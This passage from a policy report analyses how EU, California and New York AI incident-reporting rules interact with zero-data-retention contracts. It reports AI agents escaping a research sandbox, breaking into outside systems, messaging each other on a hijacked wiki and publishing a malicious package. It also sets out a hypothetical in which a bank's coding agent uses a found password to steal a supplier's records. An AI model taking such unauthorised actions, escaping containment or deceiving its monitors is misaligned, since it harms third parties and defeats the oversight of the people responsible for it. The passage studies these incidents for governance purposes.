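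The bank can't leave this job to its supplier, though. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns in a guide that a system often outlasts the contract under which a supplier logs its activity.

None of this applies yet, because an EU regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 (described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

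### Incidents involving the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable models. Their providers must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, without undue delay. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

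A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in qualifies only if it has one of these results. The provider must then document that incident, which is a much smaller task than storing every conversation.

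Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Most leading Western AI companies signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signatories agree to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging. The Code does not require a central store of prompts, so a customer-held log seems to fit its approach well.

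The Code is more demanding about incident reports. A signatory agrees to describe the outputs that led to an incident and the inputs behind them, or to record that it lacks this information. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also keep incident documentation for at least five years. That documentation could include prompts the provider already holds, so the provider might keep a flagged conversation much longer than the contract's usual retention period.

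OpenAI has filed a report about the German programming wiki where its agents left each other messages. A Commission spokesperson said that such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

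### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

By July 31, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

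The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. As of December 6, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A company can also be fined for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. But a provider that never stored a customer's prompts can truthfully say it doesn't have them. The companies in these cases do have transcripts.

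The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. OpenAI says the main model involved was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

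One way around this defence is for the Commission to argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, which people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg. The Act gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But if the exemption covers an unreleased model completely, that duty doesn't apply to it either.

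The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in a closed environment, so a court might treat this as a laboratory test that went wrong.

The defence is weaker for models already on sale. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, so it matters whether the test in which it published a malicious package took place before or after that date. A customer's agent is a clearer case because it runs on a released model, so the exemption would not protect the developer.

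### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect a year later, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

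- someone gains access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most break-ins would cause far less harm.

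The New York details below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The list of what a New York report must contain comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the California deadlines come from a copy of the statute on CounselStack.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
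| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Yes; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to police or a public safety agency | No separate deadline |
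| Contents of the report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds inputs and outputs |
| Duty to keep all prompts | No | No | No |

Lawyers disagree about how much these definitions leave out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that SB 53's deception category requires no actual harm and excludes only tests designed to produce the deception. The test OpenAI was running when its models escaped their sandbox was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that SB 53 covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes that kind of test.

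Arnold and Llerena still doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, because it would be hard to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to tell whether it meets the definition, even though reports are meant to bring out that information.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can leave a developer without a model's written reasoning or instructions. The developer could need the reasoning to decide whether the model deceived it, and the instructions to decide whether the model was out of control. Without them, the developer may not be able to tell whether it has to report an incident.

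Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In New York, a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for not following its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that wrote in its framework that it keeps all prompts for 30 days to detect attacks would therefore have a legal reason to keep doing so until it changed the framework.

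### No federal replacement yet

In December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. A House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

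After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), the act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down powerful systems. A developer could meet that requirement without storing prompts.

As of early December, Smith expects the mix of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). If Congress passes one at least as strict as California's, California could accept reports made under it in place of those state law requires.

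### A ZDR customer's agent breaks into another company

Suppose a bank uses a coding agent through OpenAI's API with ZDR. On March 1, 2027, an employee asks the agent to find out why a supplier's invoices don't match the bank's records. The agent finds an old administrator password in a file, uses it to enter the supplier's database, and copies 4,000 customer records. On March 10, the supplier notices the login.

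| Company | Record it may have | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Server logs | The login, the bank's network address and the copied records |
| Bank | Transcripts on the employee's computer, or a customer-held log | The employee's request, the password and each command |
| OpenAI | Account metadata, and perhaps a safety signal | When the agent was active, how much it was used, and whether software suspected an attack |

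The supplier would probably trace the login to the bank first, and the bank would find the agent's commands in its transcripts. OpenAI might learn of the break-in only if its software raised an alert or the supplier or the bank told it.

Under the state laws, OpenAI would probably not have to report the break-in, because nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive OpenAI. The bank has no duty under these laws either, because it didn't train the model. The supplier, and perhaps the bank, would probably have to report the stolen data under data breach laws.

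If the supplier's customers are in the EU, OpenAI might have to report the theft of their data to the AI Office as a serious incident, because the theft could breach laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI would have to ask the bank for the inputs and outputs, or record that it doesn't have them.

Suppose instead that the agent enters a hospital's network and disables a system, and a patient is injured. The hospital tells OpenAI on March 10. If OpenAI has lost control of the model, this is a critical safety incident. But if the bank's employee told the agent to attack the hospital, the agent may have done what its user wanted. OpenAI can't tell which happened without the text, which only the bank has.

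OpenAI could still file a state report without the text. It could get the date and the injury from the hospital, write a short description, and state that a customer was using the model. If the hospital's account gave OpenAI enough reason to believe an incident had occurred, New York's deadline would be March 13. California's would be March 25 if OpenAI discovered the incident on March 10. Both states let developers amend their reports, so OpenAI could add what the bank found. If patients were still in danger, OpenAI would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

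A 30-day log would let OpenAI read the requests without the bank's help, but only until March 31. If the hospital traced the attack to the bank's agent in mid-April, OpenAI would not have the text of the requests under either arrangement, unless it had saved them separately. Several of the labs' own incidents went undiscovered for more than 30 days.

### Why the choice still belongs to the contract

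These laws do not override zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. A provider can promise not to store prompts, report the incidents it learns of, and still comply with every one of these laws. The laws may even favor providers that know less, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and a provider with no logs will discover fewer incidents.

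Pressure on ZDR is more likely to come from the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office has already asked how companies monitor the use of their models. If it found that a provider was missing serious attacks because its software checked only one request at a time, it could demand better monitoring. The provider could then start storing prompts or search logs that its customers hold, and it would have to show the AI Office that its choice worked.

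Legislators could also ask for more text in reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours transparency rules as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to demand more detail after an incident. New York's new office may already be able to require some of that detail through its regulations.

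Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law that would make companies publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. If the law covered only a lab's own tests, it wouldn't affect customers' contracts. If it also covered customers' agents, a customer such as a bank would have to either keep the traces itself or let its provider keep them.
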